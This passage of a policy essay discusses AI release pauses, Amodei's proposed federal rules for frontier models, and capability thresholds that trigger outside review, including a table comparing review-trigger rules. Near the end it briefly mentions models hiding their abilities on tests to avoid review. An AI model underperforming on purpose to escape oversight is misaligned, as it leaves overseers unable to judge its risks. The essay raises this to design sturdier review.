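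The GovAI researchers feared that dropping the pause commitment would make dangerous releases more likely, but nine months later Anthropic paused its releases anyway. This is some evidence that a company can hold back without a binding rule. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if it did not want to pause, which is when a commitment matters most.

The delays may also have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that postponing pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. Both could be right, because a delay can erase much of a company's lead without greatly slowing the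 technology.

### Amodei's proposals for Congress

In the same essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, test the models.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
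- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
- The government controls the pace of development, either by limiting computing power for AI research or by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei supports either method of control but prefers blocking models, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He would let the government block both releases and internal training, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.

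The last principle would bring back the kind of commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, but would bind every developer. This is consistent with the company's argument that it could not follow such a rule alone. It also partly addresses the GovAI researchers' point that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. But a law would not make the thresholds easier to measure. Lifland, who favors limits on computing power, expects contested judgments about which models to block, but would still rather have the government make them than leave them to the companies.

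Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. A company that could still be liable after passing every test would have a reason to keep investigating a model that scored just below a cutoff.

### A line that starts an inquiry

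The four-fifths rule's drafters meant it to prompt further inquiry, and AI developers could keep fixed lines for the same purpose. Crossing a developer's cutoff could trigger an outside review, and the reviewers could use all the evidence to decide which safeguards the model needs.

METR's review of Anthropic's July models found that the risk was low but that the models had plausibly crossed a research threshold. This supports separating the question of whether a line has been crossed from the choice of safeguards. If crossing a line automatically determines the safeguards, a developer has to dispute one of those findings to act on the other. If it only starts a review, the developer can accept both.

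How well this works depends on where the trigger is. Suppose reviewers flag 90 percent of models at or above a 50 percent threshold and wrongly flag 10 percent of those below it. The table compares four rules for a test of 100 tasks, assuming the reviewers' errors are unrelated to the score.

| Rule | Model at the threshold goes without safeguards | Model at 40% gets unnecessary safeguards |
|---|---|---|
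| A score of 42 or more triggers safeguards | 4% | 38% |
| A score of 42 or more triggers a review | 14% | 4% |
| A score of 50 or more triggers a review | 51% | Under 1% |
| Every model gets a review | 10% | 10% |

A trigger for outside review set at the threshold itself performs badly, because about half the models exactly at the threshold never reach the reviewers. A trigger with a guard band, a margin below the threshold, does much better. Anthropic's duty of outside review has no such margin, because it begins only once the company concludes that a model is over its research threshold. A lower trigger would have brought in reviewers while the company was still unsure whether the model was over the threshold.

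Adding a review greatly reduces false alarms but raises the miss rate from 4 to 14 percent, because reviewers can dismiss correct alarms and never see the models that didn't trigger one. The agencies that enforced the four-fifths rule could act on other evidence even when an employer's ratio was above 0.80, and reviewers of AI models would need the same freedom. Test scores are also least useful when a model hides its abilities. Koessler and colleagues suggest using training compute as an initial filter. If every model above a compute cutoff went to review, none of them could avoid it by doing badly on a test, although small but capable models might still escape review.

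The reviewers also need some power over the outcome. The four-fifths rule was backed by agencies that could investigate and courts that could rule against an employer. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer can publish criticism, but the company decides what to do. Amodei's proposals would give the government the final decision if Congress adopted them.

Finally, a review may be inconclusive, as Active Site's laboratory trial was. The developer would need to have committed in advance to a rule-out standard for such cases. That commitment is also a bright line, but it depends on whether the reviewers have cleared the model, which is much easier to establish than what the model can do.
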